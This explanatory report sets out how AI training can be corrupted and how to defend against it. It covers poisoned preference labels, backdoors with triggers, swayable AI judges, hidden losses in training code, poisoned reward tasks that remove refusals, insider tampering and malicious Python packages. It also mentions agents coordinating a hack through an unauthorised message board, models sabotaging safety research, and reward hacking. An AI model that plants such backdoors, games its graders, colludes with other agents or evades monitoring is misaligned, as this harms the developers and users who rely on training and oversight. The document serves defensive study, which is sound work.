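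Flipping a selected 5% of the labels raised the model's average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of its answers were longer than the clean model's. With random flips among comparisons where the shorter answer had won, 57% were longer. The selected flips also did less damage to safety, with 9.9% of answers harmful, compared with 13.7% for random flips and 7.4% for the clean model. The same approach made another model use exclamation marks in 76% of its answers, up from 2%. Length and punctuation are not really values, but the experiment shows that an attacker can change one preference while limiting the effect on safety, which a developer is most likely to test.

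*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack closer to propaganda, poisoning 3% of a preference dataset so that a trigger would make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The attack requires rewriting the preferred answers as well as adding the trigger, so a supplier of whole records could carry it out more easily than an annotator who can only choose between answers. Across 21 widely used models trained with DPO, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points.

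Model size did not predict how vulnerable a model was to tampering. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, larger ones were generally more vulnerable, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was much less vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter version. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from a small test model applies to the large one it plans to release.

In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped labels in 5% of another dataset to make models worse at one quality when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness and instruction-following declined more than truthfulness and honesty. The researchers also planted backdoors that depended on the year stated in the prompt. Llama 3 8B became much less helpful when the prompt stated either of the two years used in the poisoned data, or either of the next two years, which had never appeared in training. A tester who tried only current dates might miss such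 a backdoor.

In the curves that Fu and colleagues fitted, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency of the planted name by roughly two to six. The fits are rough, and one predicts a frequency above 100% at the 3% share used in the experiments. But they suggest that a defence could remove most of the damage by reducing an attacker's share from 3% to 1%, without finding every false label.

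### Why accuracy hides the damage

In March 2026, Wu measured how reward models respond to false labels that have no trigger. He trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons, flipping up to half of the labels at random. The average margin between the chosen and rejected answers halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

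Accuracy barely changed over much of this range. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer comparing accuracy figures from two separate samples would need around 43,000 test comparisons in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.9-point fall.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why margins shrink before accuracy falls, but it doesn't fit Gemma's result exactly. It predicts that flipping 25% of labels should at least halve any margin. Gemma's margin may have shrunk less because Wu trained it for only one pass through the data, which was too little to fit the labels fully. The 32.6% figure is also an estimate from a curve, since Wu tested nothing between 30% and 50%. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than either of these, so they might tolerate more false labels, or the damage might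 be harder to detect.

Comparing the models on individual pairs revealed more than comparing their overall accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa disagreed with its clean version on about 11% of pairs, getting some wrong that the clean version got right and vice versa. A statistical test on 8,552 pairs detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in every trial. The test requires a reward model known to be clean, which few developers have.

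Wu also tested whether the damage would affect a model's answers. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The clean model's picks improved the average score by 0.335, but those of the model trained on 50% false labels barely improved it. That model had learned to favour longer answers, and the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. A developer who watched only those scores would think training was going well. Wu did not run reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that the damaged reward model selects answers poorly, but not that training against it would corrupt a policy.

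Which labels Wu flipped mattered as much as how many. Flipping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins almost destroyed the reward signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Wu argues that reward models learn mostly from close calls. This seems to conflict with the DPO experiments, where the clearest comparisons were the most useful to poison. The trigger used in those experiments may explain the difference, because it lets a model learn the reversed preference for marked prompts without having to reconcile it with unaltered labels elsewhere. RankPoison preferentially flips comparisons that the clean model scores about equally, because flipping them is less likely to be noticed. A defender who can afford to recheck only some labels therefore can't safely limit the check to close calls or to clear ones.

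### What the theory guarantees

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how many preference labels an attacker needs to flip in a simplified form of DPO that uses a log-linear model. In this model, each possible answer has a fixed list of features ψ, and its probability is proportional to exp(ψ · θ). Training changes only the weights θ.

Let m be β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The gradient of the loss for that comparison is −σ(−m)∇m. Flipping the label changes it to σ(m)∇m, and because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the difference is exactly ∇m. In a log-linear model,

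∇m = β · (ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)),

which stays the same throughout training. Each flip therefore adds a fixed push, and the attacker has to find a set of pushes that moves the trained model to a chosen target.

Let g be the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target. To reach the target exactly, the attacker needs flips whose combined push cancels g. If every feature vector has length at most one, each flip pushes by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. For example, if ‖g‖ were 10 and β were 0.1, the minimum would be 50 flips. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target. Those conditions are easier to meet when the comparisons push in many different directions.

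A developer could use these results to rule out an attack only for a specified target, and failing to meet the conditions doesn't prove that an attack exists. The larger limitation is that the results assume a log-linear model, whose features are fixed. Fine-tuning a language model also changes its features, and Yang and colleagues show that the effect of flipping a label then generally depends on the model's current weights. A similar result does hold for a reward model that computes its score from fixed features.

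Their experiments used small sets of real preferences from Reddit. They built each test so that flipping a known number of labels, either 7 of 50 or 10 of 401, would solve it, and checked whether their two algorithms could find a solution. Both algorithms found all seven flips in the smaller test, and the faster one took about 0.14 milliseconds. Working out which labels to flip is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for an attacker with full access to a small dataset, but the results don't show that flipping ten labels could redirect a large language model.

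Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the number of new comparisons an attacker must add to a DPO dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. Such an attack has to outweigh the honest data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

### User ratings and AI judges

Some attackers can tamper with preference data by rating answers as ordinary chatbot users, without a job at a labelling company. Rando and Tramèr warned in 2023 that preference data would become even harder to check if developers automatically trained on ratings from millions of chatbot users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that uses only prompts and ratings. The attacker prompts a chatbot so that it sometimes produces a false claim and sometimes an ordinary answer, and gives the false claim a thumbs up. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model can repeat the claim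 to people who never saw the attacker's prompt.

Each person contributes only a tiny share of a popular chatbot's ratings, but that offers little protection on an obscure subject. If only 40 users have rated answers about a small company, an attacker with 50 accounts would outnumber them. It is safer to use ratings only to decide which conversations paid annotators review, and to have the model answer again without the user's instructions, but the developer then loses much of the cheap data that made user ratings attractive.

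AI judges avoid this problem but can be swayed in other ways. Wu had 15 language models each pick an answer, then told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When he instead told the judges that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. Developers should therefore record a judge's first answer and keep outside comments out of its conversation. Even then, a policy or an attacker could put instructions to the judge inside the answers being judged.

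An AI judge repeats its bias on every comparison, and asking the same model three times won't remove it. Adding a second judge from another developer gives some protection, as does having people relabel a sample of the comparisons.

### Reward models from outside

Training a reward model is expensive, so some developers download one. They then depend on labels they have never seen and on a publisher who could have used any proportion of false ones. That publisher doesn't face the limits a lone annotator does, such as having to corrupt 5% of the data.

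A hidden trigger in a downloaded reward model may have little effect, because the policy learns the backdoor only if the trigger appears in the developer's own training prompts or in the policy's answers. A general bias towards one company or party is more dangerous, since it can affect every relevant answer during training. The developer should evaluate the policy with a different reward model from the one used to train it, because otherwise the bias will raise the policy's test scores.

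Honest errors in public preference data can be just as serious. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. A developer that had downloaded only a reward model trained on those labels could not have found the bug this way, because it would not have had the labels.

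The most useful check is to collect a few thousand comparisons independently and measure how often the downloaded model agrees with them on each subject. This costs much less than labelling a full training set. It would find a strong bias on any subject the comparisons cover, but not a bias that depends on an unknown trigger.

### Defences and their costs

Most of these defences limit what one dishonest annotator can do. Fewer of them work when the labelling company is dishonest or an intruder controls its systems.

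| Defence | What it limits best | Main cost | If the labelling company is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators per comparison | False labels on clear comparisons | Two or three times the labelling bill | Fails unless another company supplies some of the labels |
| Hidden test items | Carelessness, and bias on subjects the items cover | Staff time to write and replace them | Works only if the company cannot recognise them |
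| Caps per annotator | One person with a large share of the labels | More people to hire and train | Fails, because the company can invent annotators |
| Noise-corrected loss | Random errors at a known rate | Noisier training | Fails against chosen flips |
| Reward models trained on separate groups of labels | False labels confined to one group | Less data per model and more computing | Works only if the groups come from different companies |
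| Fixed in-house test set | Bias without a trigger | Expert time and secrecy | Still works |

Giving each comparison to three annotators and taking the majority vote reduces the harm from malicious annotators on clear comparisons, but can increase it on close ones. Suppose 5% of annotators always pick the worse answer. On clear comparisons, where honest annotators are right 98% of the time, these attackers add 4.9 percentage points of error with one annotator per comparison and 1.2 with three. On close calls, where honest annotators are right 75% of the time, they add 3.8 points with one annotator and 4.4 with three, because honest annotators often split and leave the attacker with the deciding vote. Three votes still produce fewer errors overall, and the developer can see who disagrees with colleagues unusually often.

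A cheaper defense is to have different people write the prompts and rank the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest this because the annotator in their attack did both. If 5% of annotators were malicious and the developer assigned the rankings at random, honest annotators would rank about 95% of the prompts containing a trigger and would teach the reward model to ignore it.

Hidden test items are comparisons whose answers the developer already knows. They catch careless workers but can easily miss an attacker who mislabels comparisons on only one subject. If 50 of an annotator's 1,000 comparisons are hidden tests, and the subject they want to corrupt makes up 2% of the work, only about one test will concern it, and one mistake in 50 looks normal. The developer has to write extra tests on the subjects that matter most and replace them before annotators recognise them.

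If each annotator may supply at most 1% of the labels, the dataset needs at least 100 annotators. This cap would stop one person from corrupting the 5% of labels that Rando and Tramèr needed, but not the 0.5% that was enough against DPO when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which comparisons to corrupt. Capping each annotator's share within each language and subject is more important than capping it across the whole dataset.

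Filters that remove suspicious comparisons have had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of examples that were hardest for the model to fit, the share of longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that removing the hardest 10% missed most of their poisoned examples. Removing the easiest 10% caught about 60% of the poisoned examples selected by confidence, but a far smaller share of those selected in other ways. An attacker who knows which filter a developer uses could choose a poisoning method that the filter misses.

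### Robust losses and separate reward models

A noise-corrected loss reverses the effect of random flips. If the developer knows that a fraction ε of labels is false, it can replace the usual loss L(m) for a margin m with

((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

A training loss can be corrected for randomly flipped preference labels so that, averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on honest labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the correction turns an observed preference p′ back into (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so a preference of 0.74 with 20% of labels flipped becomes 0.9 again. The guarantee assumes that the developer knows ε and that every label was equally likely to flip. The correction also amplifies the noise in a limited dataset, increasingly as ε approaches 50%.

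Noise correction fails against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In the political party example, the attacker flipped 0.8% of the whole dataset and changed one preference from 0.9 to 0.1. Correcting for a 0.8% flip rate would move that preference slightly further in the wrong direction, to 0.093. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, the noise-corrected form of DPO barely reduced the average success of their attack, from 30.0 to 28.6. IPO, a variant designed to overfit less, reduced it to 22.7, which is still substantial.

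Training several reward models on labels from different people can limit the damage a dishonest annotator does. A developer could divide annotators into five groups, train one reward model on each group's labels, and use the median score in reinforcement learning. A single dishonest annotator would then corrupt at most one of the five models. Training five models on the same labels with different random starting points would not help, because all five would learn from the same false labels. The drawbacks are that each model is trained on only a fifth of the data and the developer has to run all five throughout reinforcement learning.

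Training a separate reward model on each company's labels also protects against a compromised supplier, provided that the companies don't share staff or subcontractors. If two companies' models disagree, the developer can't tell from that alone which one is wrong, so it needs a third company or trusted staff to decide. The models may also disagree without any tampering, because the two workforces have different political views or understood the instructions differently.

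### A test set that the supplier never sees

The most dependable check on a labelling company is a fixed set of comparisons that the developer's staff write, label and keep secret. The set should concentrate on value-laden subjects such as political parties, the developer's competitors, honesty towards users and obedience to the developer's leaders. Staff should record the reward model's accuracy and margins for each subject, because an average over many subjects can hide a reversal in one.

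Detecting a general fall in label quality takes many comparisons. If staff normally agree with an honest company's labels 75% of the time, they would need to relabel about 2,400 comparisons to have an 80% chance of noticing that the company had flipped 5% of its labels at random. Reversed labels on a single subject are much easier to detect. If staff relabelled 20 comparisons on one subject, an honest company would match them on ten or fewer only 1.4% of the time, while a company that had reversed the preference would do so 99.6% of the time. Checking 200 subjects this way would take 4,000 comparisons and produce about three false alarms, which staff could resolve by labelling more examples.

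The developer's own employees could still tamper with this test set, so at least two people should approve any change to it. The test set also can't reveal a backdoor unless one of its prompts happens to contain the trigger. To guard against the backdoors it misses, the developer has to control who writes the training prompts and use fresh prompts for reinforcement learning.

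## Protecting training code and automatic graders

An attacker who can edit the training code can corrupt a model's values without false labels or poisoned documents. Training repeats a short loop many thousands of times, so one altered line in that loop can affect every update to the weights, while a poisoned document affects only the updates that use it.

| Part of the loop | Its job | What a small change could do |
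|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Picks the examples for each update | Skip the safety examples, or repeat a chosen few |
| Grader or reward model | Scores the model's outputs | Reward one kind of bad answer, or swap right and wrong |
| Loss function | Combines scores and penalties into one number to minimise | Remove the KL penalty, or add a hidden second aim |
| Optimiser | Changes the weights to reduce the loss | Push the weights in the opposite direction |

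OpenAI's 2019 sign error was an accident of this kind, and somebody could make the same change on purpose.

### A hidden aim in the loss function

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes the loss. Their attacker contributes to a shared code library and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. During training, the altered code makes poisoned copies of some examples, computes a second loss on them and adds it to the ordinary one:

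total loss = α₀ · (loss on the real task) + α₁ · (loss on the hidden task).

The best values of α₀ and α₁ depend on the model and data, which the attacker can't see, so the code computes them during training.

In one experiment, a model was trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Adding a backdoor lowered its accuracy only from 91.4% to 91.3%, but raised its success at the hidden task, labelling any review that mentioned a particular director as positive, from 53% to 98%. Another model counted the faces in photographs. With a backdoor, it could also identify four chosen people 62% of the time when one pixel was switched off, and its counting accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. These were small classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to language models, but language models also learn by minimising a loss.

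Checking the dataset would not reveal this attack, because the poisoned examples exist only in the computer's memory during training. Limiting the influence of unusual examples, a defence that works fairly well against poisoned data, also failed because the altered code could add its hidden loss to every batch. The backdoor still worked 99% of the time.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code libraries checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. More thorough tests might also miss the attack, since the attacker designs the extra loss to preserve normal behaviour, as *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) concluded that code poisoning could reach more victims than other backdoor attacks, because many developers build on the same low-level code. An insider at one company would reach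 fewer victims but could watch the results and adjust the attack.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the sequence of calculations behind the loss with a signed reference copy at every update. If an attacker added a second loss, the extra calculations would make the sequences differ. This assumes that the attacker can't change the reference copy or the optimiser. The comparison would also miss a tampered grader, because the loss function receives only the grader's score, not the calculations behind it.

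### Graders and purchased tasks

Many developers train reasoning models by sampling several answers to each problem and comparing their scores. In a common method called GRPO, which Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, set out, answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of scores for that problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If somebody swaps right and wrong, so that each score r becomes 1 − r, every advantage changes sign and training favours the wrong answers just as strongly.

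Random grading errors are less harmful. If a grader accepts wrong answers with probability ρ₀ and rejects right ones with probability ρ₁, right answers score higher on average by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. The grader therefore still favours right answers as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. With rates of 10% and 20%, the gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections for such errors, one of which works like the noise-corrected loss for preference labels.

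Like that loss, the correction fails if an attacker chooses the errors. Suppose the attacker changes a grader to accept any program containing a particular security flaw. If only one answer in 1,000 contains the flaw, the grader's overall error rate hardly changes, but the policy earns a reward each time it writes a program with the flaw.

An attacker who supplies training tasks may be able to corrupt a model without changing the grader. Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in maths, science or coding. Each poisoned task combined a trigger, an ordinary problem and a harmful request. The grader checked only the answer to the problem. If the model refused the request, it stopped before answering the problem and earned no reward, so training discouraged refusals.

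After training on the maths set, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 67.1% of triggered requests, up from 13.9%, and Llama 3 8B to 75.7%, up from 9.0%. Without the trigger, both models were about as safe and capable as versions trained on clean tasks. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The trigger was a set of rules and sample conversations, much longer than a rare word, and the tasks contained openly harmful requests, so a content filter would probably have caught many of the tasks. Developers should still screen purchased tasks as carefully as other training data, and have a second model check the parts of each answer that the grader ignores.

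### The ByteDance case

The best-known allegation of tampering with training code concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern from its commercial technology team that August (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). ByteDance said that rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or large models. TechNode reported that ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and that he had repeatedly denied involvement.

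He gave his own version in a podcast in October 2026. Former teammates published a long technical report the same day, and the accounts differ widely.

| | ByteDance | Former teammates | Former intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| What he did | Tampered with code to disrupt a research project | Altered stored data, the data loader, the optimiser and other code, and stopped jobs | Stopped a colleague's jobs about five times |
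| Why | Unhappy with how the company allocated resources | Reject his explanation, because the first project affected used fewer than 100 GPUs | Angry that the colleague was stopping other people's jobs |
| Effect | Disrupted internal research | Months of failed runs on two projects | Disrupted that colleague's experiments only |

The former intern said in the interview that he had asked GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the jobs, and that this was not poisoning (Yang, 2026, for DoNews). A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and a public apology, according to the news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). He accepts the award. ByteDance's appeal was pending in October 2026, and the appeal court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December.

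Three people signed the teammates' report. Ifeng checked their public profiles and took them as some support for the document's authenticity. Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises the technical claims but warns that they come from one side and that the former intern had not answered them in detail. The court's award confirms that he broke his contract but doesn't settle whose technical account is right.

According to the report, the faults looked like ordinary instability. In March 2024 an image model kept producing broken pictures, and the engineer suspected that shared storage was losing data. The problem stopped when he downloaded the original files again and locked them. Between May and July, training runs for a video model failed increasingly often, eventually every two or three hours. Sometimes one machine out of a hundred malfunctioned, then worked perfectly when engineers tested it alone.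 They suspected network problems or numerical errors in PyTorch, their training library, and worked in shifts around the clock.

The report alleges that one altered file occasionally reversed the optimiser on some machines, so the weights moved in the direction that increased the loss. Other changes allegedly kept the monitoring readings normal. It also says the intern attended the debugging meetings, where he would have learned what colleagues planned to check next.

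On 30 July an engineer inspecting a machine that kept failing found that somebody had altered PyTorch's data-loading code on it. Login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owners had logged in. The next day, the report says, investigators found scripts in his personal directory that matched the earlier faults.

If the report is right, somebody changed the installed copy of a library rather than the source code that colleagues reviewed. Comparing the installed file's hash with that of the official release would have exposed the change almost immediately, but checking modification dates might not have, because the scripts allegedly restored them. The alleged changes damaged the models' abilities rather than their values, but somebody with the same access to a language model's training could alter its rewards.

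### Two-person approval

If one person can change the training code alone, the developer has to trust everyone who has that access. Suppose 40 people have it, and each has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

If every change needs a second person's approval, a malicious engineer needs an accomplice. The chance that at least two of the 40 turn malicious in the same year, if they do so independently, is

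1 − 0.999⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁹ ≈ 0.08%.

That is about 50 times lower, and the real chance of collusion should be even lower, because the two people would have to find each other and agree on a plan.

Stolen accounts can undo most of this benefit. If an intruder has a 0.5% yearly chance of breaking into the system that manages everyone's logins, that risk is more than six times the risk of two colleagues colluding. A former employee can sometimes get the same access without breaking in. In October 2026, Shanghai police said that a man who had failed his probation at a consumer goods company found that his account and another former employee's still worked. According to am730, he took over the other account and changed the commission settings, and the company lost millions of yuan in four hours. A rule requiring approval from two accounts would not stop one person who controlled both.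 Developers should close people's accounts on the day they leave and require a physical security key for each approval.

Careless review is probably a bigger problem than collusion. If reviewers miss a malicious change 30% of the time, the yearly risk is 3.9% × 0.3, or about 1.2%, which is 15 times the figure for collusion. An attacker whose rejected changes look like honest mistakes can try again. After five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 83%, and the yearly risk rises to 3.3%. The attacker may also know which colleague approves changes without checking them, and when, so the developer should assign reviewers at random. The developer can measure how often reviewers miss problems by occasionally submitting changes with harmless, deliberate faults.

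### Running only reviewed code

Reviewing source code helps only if the training machines run the reviewed code. A build server should assemble the software from approved source, sign the result, and record its hash. The training machines should run only software signed this way, and engineers should not be able to edit installed files on a running machine. Outside packages should go through the same process, since they can also carry malicious code.

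Settings need the same protection as code, because someone can weaken the KL penalty, choose a different grader or skip part of the dataset by editing one line in a settings file or adding an option when starting a run. The saved record of a run should therefore include its full settings and the hash of every grader.

These rules slow down research, because engineers often fix problems by editing code on a live machine. A reasonable compromise is to allow such edits in small experiments but not in any run whose checkpoints could end up in a released model.

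### Testing the sign and ranking of rewards

A short test can check the sign of the whole training loop. The developer takes a small model, gives it one known answer y with advantage A, and makes a single update. With learning rate η, basic gradient training changes the log-probability of y by about

η · A · ‖∇ log π(y)‖².

The squared term can't be negative, so a good answer should become more likely and a bad one less likely. If the opposite happens, something between the grader and the optimiser has the wrong sign. To test the KL penalty, the developer can take a model that has already moved away from its starting checkpoint, set every reward to zero, and check that an update moves the model back towards that checkpoint. Running both tests would catch every wrong combination of signs that could explain the 2019 incident.

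A single test can miss a change that only takes effect occasionally, as the reversed optimiser at ByteDance allegedly did. If 1% of updates go the wrong way, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Comparing machines is more efficient. In a common arrangement, each machine holds a full copy of the model and applies the same update, so the copies should stay identical. Regularly comparing hashes of the weights would reveal a machine whose optimiser behaved differently.

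Graders also need tests on pairs of answers where the better one is known. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could calculate every answer's true score. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and earned points for citing the factors that decided the outcome. The researchers made seven kinds of flawed grader. Before training, they measured most of these graders' "selection error", the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counting as half.

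A grader that checked only whether the model stated the right decision had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than guessing. A second grader, which ignored irrelevant factors, had an error of 20.8%, and training with it taught the model to pad its explanations. The model's score from that grader ended at 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact grader raised the true score to 0.87. A grader's selection error, and whether it scored answers too high or too low, helped predict the kind of damage training would do, but the size of the damage varied between repeat experiments. The graders had realistic flaws rather than an attacker's targeted changes, so a test set also needs pairs on the subjects an attacker would most want to corrupt.

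A grader can change significantly while its selection error stays low. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one access rule, 10.1% of the program's decisions changed, but a grader based on that program had a selection error of only 4.2%. Running each new grader and the last approved version on the same cases helps reveal such changes. In this example, 30 random cases would have a 96% chance of including at least one changed decision. Deleting the least important rule changed 2.3% of decisions, and a 95% chance of finding one of those would require about 130 cases.

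### Reference runs, alarms and stopping

Before each large run, a developer can train a small model with the same code on fixed data and compare the run with earlier approved ones. Results vary a little even when nothing has changed, so it takes several clean runs to establish what is normal. If clean runs take between 59 and 61 minutes, for example, one that takes 66 is worth investigating. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's hidden loss needed extra time and memory, but they point out that this reveals an attack only if the developer has stable baselines, which many popular frameworks lack.

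The reference run should cover the whole training schedule, because a run that stopped early would miss an attack that starts late. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the computation their attack needed by altering only 10% of batches, or by starting it when training was nearly complete. Staff should then test the small model's skills and ask it a fixed set of questions about values. Even a full reference run would miss malicious code that activates only for large models.

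Alarms on reward and KL curves can catch problems that start later. In the earlier example of a good, a dull and a vile answer, reversing the reward raises the optimal policy's KL divergence from 0.30 to 1.06, because the vile answer was rare in the starting model. An alarm based on reference runs could detect the difference. But the reward curve might look healthy. If the training code records the reversed score, the average rises from −0.50 to 0.59 as the answers get worse, while the original score falls from 0.50 to −0.59.

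Even without a sign error, reward can rise as a model gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose correctness fell during training while the reward from its imperfect grader rose. Using audits to correct the training reversed the trend. A developer should therefore have a separate program load saved checkpoints and score their answers with a different grader. This also protects against altered training code that sends false readings to the monitoring system.

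An alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it. Whoever is on duty should be able to pause a run without asking the project's leader, and the run should pause automatically if no one responds. At $3 per GPU-hour, stopping 1,000 GPUs for four hours costs $12,000, which is small compared with the cost of retraining a corrupted model. Staff will hesitate to pause runs if managers blame them for false alarms.

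### When AI agents write and review the code

Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that its Claude models help develop later ones by generating training data, writing research code, monitoring AI agents and assessing trained models. It also describes a worst case in which a model deliberately inserts bugs that make the next generation less safe.

Two-person approval offers much less protection when the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model. If there is a 1% chance that the model has corrupted values, there is also a 1% chance that both copies do, and adding more copies as reviewers doesn't lower it. For two independent people who each had a 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance would be 0.01%. Using another developer's model as the reviewer should help, although the two models may have learned from some of the same text and have the same blind spots.

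Different agents may also cooperate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their hack of Hugging Face. Those agents weren't reviewing each other's code, but the incident is a good reason not to assume that separate agents act independently. A reviewing agent should have no way to communicate with the agent that wrote the code, and it should treat comments in the code as untrusted, because they could contain instructions to approve it.

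Before letting a model review code, developers can test whether it is willing to sabotage research. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, describe two such tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on four Claude models. One gives a model opportunities to sabotage safety research without prompting it to. The other starts the model partway through work in which sabotage has already begun, to see whether the model continues the sabotage. Neither test would reliably reveal a backdoor.

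People cannot carefully read everything that a large number of coding agents produce, but the loss function, optimiser, data loader and graders are a small part of the code, so two people should still approve every change to these, to the run's settings, and to the tests that check them. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it counts as one person.

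## Keeping malware out of packages, model files and shared platforms

A company can require two people to approve every change to its own training code, but most of the code on a training machine comes from elsewhere. Engineers install PyTorch and other Python packages, which install further packages. If a run depended on 200 packages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be about 18%. Any compromised package could read the training data, change a grader's scores in memory or overwrite a checkpoint.

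### How outside code comes to run

Engineers get most packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. If a settings file lists a package without a version, the installer usually installs the newest one. A malicious release can then enter the cluster the next time somebody rebuilds the software, even though nobody at the company has changed a line. Some packages also run a script during installation, before any program uses them.

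Attackers can also target build systems. When a project's maintainers accept a change, a build server typically tests the code, packages it and publishes the result using stored credentials. An attacker who can run a command on that server can add malware to the package without changing the public source code, so reading the source won't reveal it.

Loading a model or dataset file can also run code. Some models come with a Python script that sets them up, and some datasets come with a script that converts their contents. Even without a script, a file may contain code if its format allows it.

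### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to save PyTorch models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of these instructions make Python call a named function. Ordinary files use this to recreate arrays of weights, but a malicious file can name a function that runs a system command. Python runs that command while loading the file, before anyone has looked at the weights. The weights may be genuine, in which case testing the model's behaviour will not reveal the malware running on the machine.

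Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has accepted only a short list of approved functions by default. Engineers can turn this protection off, for example when an old checkpoint won't load.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, has no instruction for calling a function. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loader can check that the positions match the shape, since a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with two bytes per weight should take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. Converting an old pickle file requires loading it once, which is best done on an isolated machine that the developer wipes afterwards.

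The format keeps malware out of the weights file, but it can't show whether someone has tampered with the weights. It also doesn't protect against malicious scripts that come with a model. According to *Fake OpenAI privacy filter Hugging Face attack* (2026), somebody copied a small OpenAI model's page on Hugging Face and added a loading script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. Engineers should refuse such scripts by default and read any they need before running them.

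### What malware in AI packages has done

In December 2022, attackers exploited the way pip, Python's installer, chooses between sources. PyTorch published a package called torchtriton on its own site for users of its nightly version, a daily test release. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip gave PyPI precedence, as Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* explains. PyTorch (2022) told anyone who had used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December to remove it.

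The malware collected user names, environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, according to Bitdefender. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The malware ran only if a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, according to a reply in the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data.

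Ultralytics, a popular computer vision package, suffered a different attack in December 2024. The attacker took over the project's automated build process and then obtained its PyPI publishing token, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Four malicious versions appeared over four days. They installed a cryptocurrency miner on victims' machines, as Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

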